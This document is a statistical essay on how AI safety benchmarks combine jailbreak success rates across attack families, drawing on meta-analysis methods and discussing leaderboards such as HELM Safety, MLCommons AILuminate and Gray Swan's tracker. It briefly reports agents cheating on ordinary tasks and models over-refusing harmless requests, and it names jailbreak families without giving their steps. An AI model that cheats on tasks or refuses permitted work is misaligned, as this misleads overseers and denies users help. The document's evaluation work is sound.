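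Splitting encodings into three has the opposite effect. A's average falls to 18.5% and B's to 21.9%, so A leads by 3.4 points. Neither change adds any information about the defences. A designer could make either one in good faith, since researchers publish more variants of the attacks that are popular with them, and a benchmark that includes every published attack will give those the most weight.

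Using the median does not prevent extra versions of an attack from changing the ranking. With three versions of adaptive search, A's median rises from 4.5% to 25% and B's from 21% to 23.5%, which reverses their order. The prompt-weighted average stays the same if the designers only relabel the existing 100 prompts. If they write 100 new prompts for each extra version, it becomes 25.3% for A and 22.3% for B, which also reverses the order.

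A partial remedy is to average in two stages, first over the variants within each technique and then over the techniques. Adaptive search then keeps one-sixth of the weight however many versions of it the benchmark contains. Somebody still has to decide which attacks are variants of one technique, ideally before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to pick a grouping that suits a favoured product.

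### Empty cells and Simpson's paradox

The first two defences have a result in every family, but a third invented defence, C, is missing one. C is five percentage points worse than A in every family, with true rates of 6%, 8%, 10%, 9%, 50% and 85%, in the order of the table. The adaptive-search runs against C crashed, so the testers have only the first five rates.

C's family-weighted average over those five families is 16.6%, and A's over all six is 23.0%. The prompt-weighted averages are 12.1% for C (109 of 900) and 14.4% for A. C has the better average under both methods, although it is worse than A in each of the five families.

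This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which one option does better in every subgroup but worse in the combined figure. It happens because the combined figures weight the subgroups differently for the two options. A's average includes a family in which attacks nearly always succeed, and C's gives that family no weight. Unequal counts alone can have the same effect on a prompt-weighted average, for instance if testers run 400 adaptive searches against one defence and 20 against the other.

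The simplest fix is to compare A and C only on the five families they share, where A averages 11.6% and C averages 16.6%. This restores the right order but leaves out the hardest family. Another is to calculate how much the missing result could change C's average. C's six-family average would be 13.8% if its unknown rate were 0% and 30.5% if it were 100%. A's 23.0% lies between these, so the six-family comparison is undecided until someone repeats the crashed runs.

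Cells are seldom empty at random. Adaptive and multi-turn attacks are more often left out because they cost more to run and are more likely to get a tester's account suspended. These families also have the highest success rates, so the average attack success rate for an incomplete row will tend to be too low.

### HELM Safety and the unit of weighting

For *HELM Safety* in 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues looked for published results for 24 prominent models on five safety benchmarks. By their table, fewer than 20 of the 120 combinations had a full evaluation on the current version of the model. They then ran all five benchmarks on all 24 models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that benchmarking of responsible AI is increasing but still lags behind AI's advances and deployment.

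Even when a row has a score for every benchmark, the weights still have to be chosen, and the five HELM Safety benchmarks differ greatly in size. BBQ, a test of social bias, has 58,492 multiple-choice questions, and Anthropic Red Team, a collection of attack attempts by human testers, has 38,961. XSTest has 450 prompts, HarmBench 321 and SimpleSafetyTests 100. Counting every prompt equally would give BBQ and Anthropic Red Team 99% of the weight. Counting every benchmark equally would give each one 20%, so one SimpleSafetyTests prompt would count as much as 585 BBQ questions. Neither set of weights is a plausible estimate of how often each problem occurs or how much it matters.

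These are the sizes of the full collections. A later release of the leaderboard, v1.17.0, covers 81 models and has 995 red-team items, according to Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*. The imbalance is much smaller in that release, but the red-team items still outnumber those from HarmBench and XSTest combined.

A benchmark's name can also mislead readers about which attack families get the weight in an average. Kaiyom and colleagues chose HarmBench to measure how well jailbreaking techniques work. But according to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, the leaderboard sends each harmful request directly in v1.17.0, whereas the original evaluation wraps the requests in 16 attack methods. Any weight on HarmBench in that leaderboard is therefore weight on what the invented table calls plain requests, and a defence with A's profile would do very well on it.

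### Three current leaderboards

Three more recent projects combine their results in quite different ways. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, launched a Safety Index on 1 December 2026 and describes it in *Toward a safer future* (2026). Gray Swan, a company that organises attacks on AI models, opened its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* to the public the same day. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the jailbreak data in the first section, set out its reporting method in a draft version, v0.5, described in *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025).

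| Leaderboard | Inputs | Main result | Refusals of harmless requests | Published beneath it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Five evaluations | One score, in which refusing harmful requests counts for more than answering harmless ones | Lower the score | Refusal rates, and a separate index for open-weight models |
| Gray Swan tracker | 17 benchmarks | A separate rate for each benchmark, with no overall score on the front page | Do not affect the chemical and biological misuse rates | A report on each model, with every result |
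| MLCommons jailbreak benchmark v0.5 | The same requests with and without attacks | The difference between the two safe rates, and a grade in five tiers | Do not affect the result | The same difference for each harm area |

The Safety Index draws on four public evaluations and one of the firm's own, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which tests whether models still refuse under common attack techniques. A single attack family can have only a small influence on a composite like this. For example, if the adversarial evaluation made up a fifth of the refusal rate, and adaptive search made up a sixth of that evaluation, a model that went from stopping every adaptive search to stopping none would lose 3.3 points.

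Artificial Analysis limits the index to harms that are almost universally condemned and have no legitimate use, which gives all other harms a weight of zero. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends on context. This makes the judge's task easier and the score less open to dispute, but the score contains no information about the omitted areas, which may matter a good deal to some buyers, such as hospitals.

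The firm also tests proprietary and open-weight models under different conditions. It reaches proprietary models through their developers' own services, and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This difference suits the firm's aim of reproducing what a motivated attacker would face, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers off. A company that plans to put its own classifier in front of an open-weight model needs results from tests that include that classifier.

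Gray Swan reports each hazard separately, so a reader who cares only about biology can look at that column alone. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards is 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures are 5.7% and 6.2%.

But hazards are harm areas, not attack families, and each of these two benchmarks pools single-turn and multi-turn attacks in its headline rate. In the MLCommons data of Maple and colleagues, the spread across attack categories was three times the spread across harm areas. If that holds for Gray Swan's models too, the front page separates results by harm area even though they vary more by attack category. Defence A could have a low rate for both chemical and biological misuse and still fail against nearly every adaptive search.

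One of the tracker's other benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The published figure is a mean over 25 scenarios, which come from 11 environments, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). This mean gives more weight to an environment with four scenarios than to one with a single scenario, just as near-copies give more weight to an attack family. Averaging by environment instead would hardly affect GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated in 0.8% of runs, but it could change the result for a model with a moderate rate that cheats in some environments and not in others.

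Gray Swan has good reason not to average across its benchmarks, because some models have results on more of them than others. In early December 2026 its tracker held 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra, nine for GPT-6.2 Sol and eight for Gemini 4 Neon. Averaging each model's results would compare different sets of tests, which is how defence C overtook A.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A defence that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero in every family. Any summary built only from attack success rates would rank it first, although nobody could use it. Artificial Analysis says this is why its score includes harmless requests related to the same types of harm.

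The effect depends on the kind of mean. If a weighted arithmetic mean gives two thirds of the weight to refusing harmful requests and one third to answering harmless ones, a model that refuses everything scores 67 out of 100. It ranks above a model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and answers 78% of harmless ones, which scores 66. A weighted harmonic mean is zero whenever either part is zero, so it would rank the model that refuses everything last. The firm calls its formula a "refusal-weighted mean", which could describe either kind.

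Scale AI, a data company, handles the same trade-off differently on its leaderboard for FORTRESS, a benchmark that Artificial Analysis adapted as one of its five inputs. The leaderboard, *Fortress*, ranks models by average risk score and shows the over-refusal score, the share of harmless requests refused, beside it. Three language models answer four to seven yes-or-no questions about each reply to an adversarial prompt, and the risk score is the average percentage of questions to which the majority answers yes.

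In one of its ranking tables, two older models share first place. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a risk score of 12.96 and refuses 21.07% of harmless requests. OpenAI's o3 has a risk score of 16.01 and refuses 7.42%. Claude is better by 3.05 points on risk and o3 by 13.65 on harmless requests, so by the tipping-weight formula, Claude comes out ahead in a weighted arithmetic mean only if risk has more than 82% of the weight. A hospital helpdesk and a weapons inspectorate might reasonably choose weights on opposite sides of that figure. However, risk score and over-refusal are measured in different units, so the 82% is meaningful only within this formula.

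The trade-off between the two scores can be extreme. In the original paper, *FORTRESS* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 had the highest risk score of the models tested, 78.05, and the lowest over-refusal score, 0.06.

Scale AI's rule for blocked prompts is in effect a rule for filling empty cells. Some providers run filters that stop a prompt before it reaches the model. Scale AI records a harm score of zero when the blocked prompt is adversarial, and does not count the block as a refusal when the prompt is harmless. A service whose filter blocked every prompt would therefore get a perfect score on both measures. Counting blocked harmless prompts as refusals would remove this problem and match what the user experiences.

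HELM Safety includes over-refusal through XSTest, which pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe lookalikes, as Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* explains. If the five benchmarks were weighted equally, these harmless prompts would count for less than a fifth of the total. The MLCommons formula has no over-refusal component, so a system that refused everything would have a perfect safe rate with and without attacks.

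### Measuring the drop from a baseline

MLCommons' main figure is a difference between two averages. Goel and colleagues call it the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = safe rate on unaltered requests − safe rate on the same requests under attack

The safe rate is the share of replies that break no rule, or 100% minus the attack success rate. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that, in the v0.5 tests, the safe rate of 39 text models fell by an average of 19.81 percentage points under attack, and 35 of the 39 received a lower grade. For five models that also read images, the average fall was 25.27 points. Version 1.0 followed in 2026, and the overall rates Maple and colleagues report for it show a fall of 7.57 points. The two versions tested different sets of models, so the smaller fall does not show that defences improved.

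Subtracting a baseline isolates the effect of the attacks, which is useful to an engineer who wants to know whether a new filter helps against them. It is a poor way to choose between products, because a model that handles plain requests badly can have a small gap. A model that complied with every request, attacked or not, would have a gap of zero. In the invented table, take the plain requests as the baseline and the pooled prompts from the other five families as the attacked condition. The success rate against Defence A rises from 1% to 23.3%, a gap of 22.3 points. The rate against Defence B rises from 15% to 23.0%, a gap of 8 points. The two are almost equally safe under attack, but B's gap is about a third of A's, and almost all of that difference comes from B's worse handling of plain requests.

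Using the same judge for both conditions, as MLCommons does, removes some judge error but not all of it. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same with and without attacks, the formula for the reported rate in the previous section gives

reported gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

If the judge labels 90% of harmful replies and 90% of harmless replies correctly, a true gap of 20 points between attacks and plain requests appears as 16. Subtracting one rate from the other removes the constant added by harmless replies wrongly flagged as harmful, but the judge's errors still shrink the gap. If the judge is also less accurate on replies to attacks than on replies to plain requests, as Schwinn and colleagues found for some judges, the reported gap mixes the change in the model's behaviour with the change in the judge's accuracy.

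The weighting of harm areas in this benchmark is unusually clear. The v0.5 prompts come from a set balanced across hazards, and v1.0 has the same number of requests for each harm area, so averaging by request and averaging by harm area give the same result. The weighting of attack families is less neutral, because v1.0 applies every attack to the same requests, so a family with three attacks counts three times as much as a family with one.

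### Whether to publish one number

A buyer choosing between two products, or an official deciding which systems meet a rule, has to combine the rates somehow. If a leaderboard gives no overall score, readers will make their own, often from the first column or the most alarming cell. A published index lets readers inspect and dispute its weights. It also gives developers a reason to be tested on everything in the index, including the parts where they do badly. Without that pressure, most of the cells that Kaiyom and colleagues checked in 2024 were empty.

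Averaging also reduces noise. If each family has only a few prompts, the separate rates may be too uncertain to use, but their mean is fairly stable.

The main argument against a single number is that averaging lets a high score in one area offset a failure in another. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, a preliminary scorecard from early 2026, gives OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex an overall score of 64 out of 100, which is the equally weighted mean of its scores on four dimensions (76.4, 100, 1.94 and 78). None of the four is near 64, and a reader who saw only the overall score would not know that one is close to zero. DeepSeek V3.2 has a higher overall score, 79, although GPT-5-Codex beats it on three of the four dimensions.

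Equal weighting is common. For example, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, averages six tests of high-risk behaviour into a Risk Index from 0 to 100 and ranks models by it, as its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes. For defences A and B, equal weighting assumes that a third of all attempts fall in the hard families. That forecast is as specific as any other, even though equal weights look impartial.

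An index can also lead developers to work on the wrong problem. If B's developer cut the success rate of plain requests from 15% to 1%, B's prompt-weighted average would fall by 5.6 points, whereas stopping every adaptive search would lower it by only 3.5. A developer who wants to move up the table will therefore work on plain requests, even if other attacks are more dangerous.

The objection about compensation is correct, but it applies only to publishing an average alone. Printing the family rates under the average adds one line per defence and lets anyone who disagrees with the weights apply their own. For two close competitors, the tipping weight is more useful than either average, because a buyer may be able to choose between them by judging whether more than about a third of the attempts on the system will come from skilled and patient attackers.

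Some decisions need no average. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* ranks models by the cost of a reliable break, and other leaderboards use win rates, the share of comparisons with rivals that a system wins. Goel and colleagues suggest that an organisation set a maximum acceptable Resilience Gap for each hazard before it releases a product. A buyer could set limits on attack success rates in the same way. Defence A would pass a 5% limit for plain requests but fail a 40% limit for any single family, while B would do the reverse. A buyer who needs both limits met should reject both defences, which a ranking by average cannot show.

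## Measuring how far attack families differ

The range is the simplest measure of how unevenly a defence performs. Maple and colleagues report that the rate of prohibited replies to unaltered requests ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. That span of almost 19 points across harm areas is much wider than the eight points under attack. But a range depends only on the highest and lowest cells. Sampling noise widens it, and it tends to grow as testers add cells.

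Medical statisticians developed methods to separate real differences from noise in meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from separate studies. An analyst can use these methods on attacks by treating each attack family as a study. The usual guide is the handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The most relevant chapter is *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026).

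### Log-odds and inverse-variance weights

The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so a success rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at a rate of 50%, negative below it and positive above it. Because they have no upper or lower limit, they are easier to model with a normal curve than the rates, which cannot go below 0% or above 100%.

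If family *j* has *sⱼ* successes in *nⱼ* attempts, its log-odds *yⱼ* and their approximate sampling variance *vⱼ* are

*yⱼ* = ln(*sⱼ* / (*nⱼ* − *sⱼ*))

*vⱼ* = 1/*sⱼ* + 1/(*nⱼ* − *sⱼ*)

Adaptive search succeeded 80 times against Defence A and failed 20 times. Its log-odds are ln 4 = 1.39 and their variance is 1/80 + 1/20 = 0.0625. Meta-analysts weight each result by its precision, *uⱼ* = 1/*vⱼ*, which is 16 in this case. The invented table then becomes:

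| Attack family | Log-odds, A | Weight, A | Log-odds, B | Weight, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | −4.60 | 3.96 | −1.73 | 51.00 |
| Role-play templates | −3.48 | 5.82 | −1.52 | 29.52 |
| Encodings | −2.94 | 4.75 | −1.39 | 16.00 |
| Optimised suffixes | −3.18 | 3.84 | −1.27 | 17.16 |
| Multi-turn escalation | −0.20 | 24.75 | −1.10 | 18.75 |
| Adaptive search | 1.39 | 16.00 | −0.62 | 22.75 |

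These weights depend on the success rate as well as the number of prompts. Plain requests have four times as many prompts as multi-turn escalation, but only four of them succeeded against A, so A's log-odds for plain requests are very uncertain and get about a sixth of the weight. The two hard families together have 69% of A's weight. The weighted mean of A's log-odds converts to a success rate of 31.0%, more than twice A's prompt-weighted average of 14.4%. For B, the corresponding rate is 20.3%.

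Meta-analysts call this a fixed-effect mean. It is a good estimate if every family has the same true rate. Deeks and colleagues warn that if the true rates differ, the mean may describe an effect that doesn't exist in any population. None of the six families has a rate near 31% against A.

### Cochran's Q and tau

Cochran's Q measures how far the families lie from the fixed-effect mean *ȳ*, relative to the noise in each:

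Q = *u₁*(*y₁* − *ȳ*)² + … + *uₘ*(*yₘ* − *ȳ*)²

With *m* families and no heterogeneity, Q averages about *m* − 1, its degrees of freedom. For six families that is 5, and noise alone pushes Q above 11.1 about one time in twenty. Defence A has a Q of 227.6, of which adaptive search contributes 77. Defence B has a Q of 21.8, which noise alone would exceed less than one time in a thousand. So if the attempts are independent, both defences have real differences between families.

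A large Q is evidence that attack families differ, but it doesn't measure how much they differ, because Q also grows with the number of families and prompts. Deeks and colleagues point out that the test often misses real differences when studies are few or small, and can detect differences too small to matter when there are many studies.

Tau, the estimated standard deviation of the true log-odds, measures the amount. DerSimonian and Laird published the simplest estimate in 1986. It takes the excess of Q over its expected value and converts it to the log-odds scale, where Σ means the sum over all families:

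tau² = (Q − (*m* − 1)) / (Σ*uⱼ* − Σ*uⱼ*² / Σ*uⱼ*)

If tau² is negative, the analyst sets it to zero. For A, tau² is 222.6 / 42.96 = 5.18, so tau is 2.28. For B, tau² is 16.8 / 123.7 = 0.136, so tau is 0.37.

Tau converts easily into a ratio of odds, which helps because few readers have a feel for log-odds. In B, a family one standard deviation above the centre has about 1.4 times the odds of success of a family at the centre. In A, it has almost ten times the odds. Measured by tau, A's families are about six times as spread out as B's.

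### I² and the number of prompts

I² is much better known than tau. It estimates the share of the observed variation that is due to heterogeneity and not to sampling noise:

I² = (Q − (*m* − 1)) / Q

A's I² is 97.8% and B's is 77.1%. Higgins and Thompson introduced I² in *Quantifying heterogeneity in a meta-analysis* (2002) because Q depends on the number of studies and tau depends on the scale of the outcome. I² lies between 0% and 100%, so reviewers can use it to compare a meta-analysis of blood pressure with one of death rates.

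I² is the ratio of heterogeneity to total variation, so it rises when heterogeneity grows and also when noise shrinks. A high I² therefore doesn't show that results are far apart, though many people read it that way. *Basics of meta-analysis*, by Borenstein, Higgins and colleagues, uses the example of a treatment with a mean effect of 50 points. A doctor wants to know whether the effect varies from 40 to 60 across populations or from 10 to 90, and I² does not give that information.

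In the invented table, suppose the testers run ten times as many prompts against B and get the same six rates. Every weight becomes ten times as large, so Q rises from 21.8 to 218.1 and I² from 77.1% to 97.7%. B's I² now matches A's on the original prompts, although the rates for B's families are no further apart than before. B's tau rises only from 0.37 to 0.42.

This calculation is slightly artificial because it enlarges the samples while keeping the estimates fixed. Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008), in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, object that real estimates would move towards their true values as the samples grew. We can answer this objection by holding B's tau fixed at 0.37 instead. With a tenth of the sampling variance, I² would then be about 97.1%, so the conclusion is the same.

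Rücker and colleagues simulated new results with a fixed tau, starting from 70 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks that had an I² of 18.6%. I² was 29.2% with four times the precision, 84.8% with sixteen times and 96.0% with sixty-four times. Tau² varied between 0.008 and 0.028 with no comparable trend. In a separate sample of published meta-analyses, I² also rose with study size after the researchers adjusted for tau.

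An attack benchmark can add prompts far more easily than a hospital can add patients, so I² will often be near 100% for reasons that have little to do with the defence. The usual labels make this worse, since A and B both fall in the 75% to 100% band, which Deeks and colleagues call "considerable heterogeneity" in their rough guide for randomised trials. They warn that such thresholds can mislead, and *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity* concludes that fixed thresholds have no theoretical justification.

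Analysts can still use I² to judge whether noise plausibly explains the differences. But someone choosing a defence needs to know how large the differences are, and Rücker and colleagues recommend tau² for that. Reviewers in other fields often leave it out. *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* found that only 26% of the meta-analyses in its sample reported tau or tau².

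### The random-effects mean and the next family

A random-effects model treats the families' true log-odds as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation tau. The estimated centre of that distribution, *M*, is the mean of the families' observed log-odds, with each family weighted by 1/(*vⱼ* + tau²), where *vⱼ* is its sampling variance. For A, the tau² of 5.18 is so much larger than any family's sampling variance that the weights are almost equal, each between 16.4% and 17.1% of the total. The standard error of *M*, SE, is one divided by the square root of the summed weights, and the 95% confidence interval for the centre is *M* ± 1.96 × SE.

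The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the centre and not the spread of the families around it. Testing more families narrows it even when the families stay as far apart as ever. The prediction interval combines the two:

prediction interval = *M* ± *t* × √(tau² + SE²)

The multiplier *t* comes from Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal curve and so allows for an uncertain tau. With *m* − 2 = 4 degrees of freedom it is 2.78. Converted back to success rates, the results are:

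| Statistic | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Q (5 degrees of freedom) | 227.6 | 21.8 |
| I² | 97.8% | 77.1% |
| Tau (log-odds) | 2.28 | 0.37 |
| Random-effects mean | 10.5% | 21.7% |
| 95% confidence interval for the mean | 1.8% to 42.9% | 16.5% to 28.0% |
| 95% prediction interval | 0.01% to 99% | 8% to 46% |

Deeks and colleagues now use *m* − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives slightly narrower prediction intervals of 0.02% to 98.5% for A and 8.9% to 44.1% for B.

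A's mean is less than half of B's, but it barely helps predict how often the next attack family will succeed. A new family similar to those tested could fail against A nearly every time or succeed nearly every time. B's interval is also wide, but a buyer can still use it for planning. A company that could tolerate a 50% success rate but not a 90% one could conclude from these intervals that B is probably acceptable and that A might not be.

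Prediction intervals can change the conclusions of medical reviews too. *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2016) examined 479 Cochrane meta-analyses that had a statistically significant average effect and some heterogeneity. In 72.4% of them, the prediction interval included zero effect or an effect in the opposite direction. In one example, a steroid for nasal polyps reduced symptoms by an average of 0.51 standard deviations. The confidence interval excluded zero, but the prediction interval ran from an improvement of 1.60 to a worsening of 0.58.

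The random-effects mean in the table is an average of log-odds, so converting it back to a rate gives the median of the assumed distribution of rates, rather than the average rate. The normal curve fitted to A has a median rate of 10.5%, but the average rate over all the families it describes is about 23%, because the few families with very high rates pull the average up. That agrees with A's family-weighted average of 23.0%. For B, which has a small tau, the median is 21.7% and the average is about 22%. A's apparent lead in this row therefore comes largely from averaging log-odds instead of rates.

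A prediction interval may also not show how likely the bad outcomes within it are. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, propose also reporting the expected share of comparable studies beyond a threshold that matters. For a buyer comparing the two defences, the probability that a new family has a true success rate above 50% is easier to act on than an interval of "0.01% to 99%". Under the *t*-distribution used for the intervals, that probability is about 22% for A and 2% for B.

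Clinical meta-analyses usually combine comparisons, such as a drug against a placebo, rather than the outcomes for one drug. A buyer comparing defences A and B can do the same by calculating an odds ratio for each attack family, which is the odds that an attack succeeds against A divided by the odds that it succeeds against B. This ratio is 0.06 for plain requests and 7.4 for adaptive search. The same formulas give a typical odds ratio of 0.42, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 2.1 and a tau of 1.98. The data are therefore compatible with either defence being better in the typical family. Under the model, A has about a 65% chance of doing better than B on a new family.

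### Families that nobody sampled

All these statements about a "new family" assume that it comes from the same population as the six in the table. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) criticises this assumption in medicine. DerSimonian and Laird assumed that each study was a random draw from "a population of potential studies", but they did not explain what that population was or why the available studies were a random sample of it. The paper argues that clinicians therefore cannot tell how to apply the resulting mean to their patients.

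The objection is stronger for attacks. Benchmark designers choose families because they are well known, cheap to run or easy to automate, whereas attackers invent new ones because the old ones have stopped working. A new family developed specifically to defeat B is not a random draw, and it will probably do better than B's prediction interval suggests. IntHout and colleagues limit the interval to settings similar to those already studied, which excludes an attack designed around a particular defence.

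Deeks and colleagues consider a prediction interval more useful for summarising the spread among the included studies than for forecasting. Read this way, "8% to 46%" describes how much B's results vary among attacks of the kinds tested. This is a weaker claim than a forecast, and it doesn't require imagining a population of attacks.

Another reply is to create the population. Designers could list every technique published in a given period, sort them into families by a written rule, and draw families at random. The interval would then have a clear meaning, but only for attacks on that list. For A, neither reply makes much practical difference, since its interval already extends to 99%. For B, the upper limit of 46% is only as reliable as the assumption that future attacks will resemble past ones.

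### Six is a small number

Six attack families would be comparable to the number of studies in an ordinary medical meta-analysis. *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* cites three summaries of the Cochrane Library, which found medians of 7, 6 and 3 studies per meta-analysis. It notes that the Q statistic is not very informative with so few studies, and that it is often hard to draw definitive conclusions about heterogeneity.

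Tau is uncertain for the same reason. The Q-profile, a standard method, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 5.6 for A's tau and 0.15 to 0.93 for B's. Both intervals are wide, but they don't overlap, so six families are enough to show that A is more uneven than B if the model is roughly right. The choice of formula matters less. The Paule–Mandel method, which several simulation studies recommend over DerSimonian and Laird's, gives 2.24 for A and 0.34 for B. *An absolute measure of heterogeneity for lnOR in meta-analysis* (2026) found in simulations that a heterogeneity measure varied less between datasets when computed from the DerSimonian–Laird estimate than from Paule–Mandel or restricted maximum likelihood, but was more biased, especially when heterogeneity was large.

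The confidence intervals for the means in the table are probably too narrow, because they ignore the uncertainty in tau. A correction by Hartung, Knapp, Sidik and Jonkman uses the *t*-distribution and generally widens them. It changes A's interval from 1.8%–42.9% to 1.1%–56.3% and B's from 16.5%–28.0% to 15.5%–29.5%. Deeks and colleagues find that the correction performs well when there is some heterogeneity, but that it can make the intervals far too wide when there are only two or three studies.

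Some researchers prefer to leave out the prediction interval. *Response to commentary on “pembrolizumab in gestational trophoblastic neoplasia”* defends a review of a cancer drug that did so. It argues that with a handful of dissimilar studies, the interval could run from near 0% to 100%, which would confuse readers and give them nothing to act on. It favours a confidence interval around the mean instead.

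A's interval is of this kind, and most of its width would remain however many families the testers added, provided that tau is near 2.28. If the centre and tau were known exactly, 95% of families would lie within 1.96 tau of the centre, which is a range from 0.1% to 91% for A and from 12% to 36% for B. A's interval is too wide to predict how often the next attack will succeed, but it does show the buyer that past results against A are a poor guide. A confidence interval of 1.8% to 42.9% would give the impression that the next attack will probably succeed less than half the time, but adaptive search already succeeds 80% of the time.

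The narrower interval may need more caution than the wide one. If the testers had not run adaptive search, B's tau would have been 0.17 instead of 0.37, its I² 43% instead of 77%, and its prediction interval 11% to 31%. The observed rate for adaptive search, 35%, lies above that interval, although by less than its standard error of about five points. Adding or removing one family can double the estimate of how much a defence's results vary between families. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises caution even when the intervals from a given method have about the right coverage on average. Deeks and colleagues encourage prediction intervals when there are five or more studies, and six families only just meets that threshold.

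Adding prompts to each family doesn't solve this problem, because tau depends on differences between families. A tester with a fixed budget who wants to know how uneven a defence is should usually add families and accept fewer prompts in each. In the invented test, 400 plain requests give a precise rate for one family but only one data point for estimating the spread. Leaving families out also reduces the information about the spread. Maple and colleagues excluded their whole category of content framing and deception because they found a limitation in how the judge handled its one attack.

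### Shared goals

Meta-analysis formulas treat studies as independent, which is reasonable when each trial recruits its own patients. Deeks and colleagues say that tests for differences between subgroups are valid only if no participant contributes to more than one subgroup. Benchmarks commonly break this rule because they apply every attack to the same harmful goals, so each goal contributes to the results of every attack family.

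When two attack families use the same goals, their rates tend to rise and fall together, because some goals are easier than others. Subtracting one rate from the other cancels this shared variation, so the difference between families is more certain than the formula for independent rates implies, and Q is likely to be too small. The average over families is less certain than the formula implies, because the shared variation does not cancel.

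Repetition within a family has the opposite effect on Q. Suppose that each family's 100 attempts are really 20 goals in five rewordings, and that the outcomes of any two rewordings of the same goal have a correlation of 0.5. The sampling variance is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times the binomial figure. If this applied to every family in the table, B's Q would fall to 7.3, which noise alone would exceed about one time in five. Its I² would be 31% and its tau 0.23, leaving little evidence that B is uneven. A's Q would still be 75.9 and its tau 2.22.

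Safety researchers handle this in different ways. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that screen prompts, compares overall success rates using a test that, as the paper openly states, treats prompts as independent. *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (2026), a study of a medical model, uses a cluster bootstrap. The study resampled whole questions at random, with replacement, a thousand times and recalculated the results each time, so all the attempts on a question stayed together. The same method would work for tau, by resampling the goals and recomputing each family's rate and then tau each time. It would measure only the uncertainty from the choice of goals, not the uncertainty from having few families.

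The MedGemma study also reports a "Cochran's Q", which tests whether several yes-or-no results on the same questions have equal rates. The Q used in meta-analysis is a different test by the same statistician, and it compares estimates from separate studies. Putting the MedGemma study's Q into the formulas for I² or tau would produce meaningless values.

### Rates near zero

If a family has no successes, its odds are zero and its log odds are undefined. Most software then adds 0.5 to both the successes and the failures. Deeks and colleagues warn against inverse-variance methods, including DerSimonian and Laird's, when events are rare, because the variance formula relies on large numbers of events.

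Defence A is close to this limit. If none of its 400 plain requests had succeeded, instead of four (1%), the log-odds for plain requests would drop from −4.60 to −6.69 after the usual correction. A rise in success rate from 45% to 87% covers the same distance on the log-odds scale. Tau gives the two changes equal weight, although few buyers would care about them equally.

If no plain requests had succeeded, A's families would be further apart, yet the DerSimonian–Laird tau would fall from 2.28 to 2.16. This is because the corrected result for plain requests would have a very large variance, so the family that moved furthest would get almost no weight.

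The best remedy is a mixed model, a regression that uses the counts of successes and failures directly and needs no correction for zeros. A simpler precaution is to repeat the calculation after adding or removing one or two successes in the cells with few successes. If tau changes a lot, its exact value means little. Analysts should also report the result in percentage points, because a change from 0% to 1% is small on that scale.

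### Two clusters and one curve

Defence A's rates fall into two clusters, with four families at 5% or below and two at 45% and 80%. The fitted normal curve is centred at 10.5%, where there are no families, and places about 44% of families between 5% and 45%. If the curve were right, six random families would all fall outside that range only about 3% of the time. The range was chosen after looking at the data, so the evidence against the curve is weaker than 3% suggests, but there is still reason to doubt it.

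Deeks and colleagues acknowledge that the shape of the distribution is hard to check and that this is a common criticism of random-effects models. With six families, no formal test could reliably distinguish two clusters from one wide curve. The clusters are easy to see in the original table or in a forest plot, which shows the six rates with their confidence intervals.

If a known property of the attacks separates the clusters, an analyst can group the families by that property and summarise each group. If not, it may be better to publish no pooled figure. Deeks and colleagues list this among the options for very inconsistent results, because an average can mislead, particularly when the direction of an effect varies. *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a review of how common breathlessness is among patients, applied a strict version of this policy. It calculated approximate prediction intervals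 on the log-odds scale and did not pool results when an interval was wider than 10%. By that rule, neither A nor B would get a pooled success rate.

Such a rule would rarely allow a summary of attack results, and it treats B's moderate spread the same as A's extreme one. It suits a review whose readers want to know how common a symptom is and can't use a wide interval. For a buyer choosing a defence, two wide intervals are more useful than none, as long as the six rates appear beside them.

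### What safety evaluations report instead

No published safety evaluation of attack families appears to report tau, I² or a prediction interval, but researchers in neighbouring areas of AI do use these methods. *Training-Free Cross-Lingual Dysarthria Severity Assessment via Phonological Subspace Analysis* (2026) tested a way of measuring the severity of a speech disorder from recordings. It treated eight collections of recordings as eight studies, pooled their correlations with DerSimonian and Laird's method and checked the results with the Hartung–Knapp–Sidik–Jonkman correction. I² was between 87% and 92%, but the correlations had the same sign in all eight collections. Knowing that they differed only in strength is more useful than knowing the I² alone.

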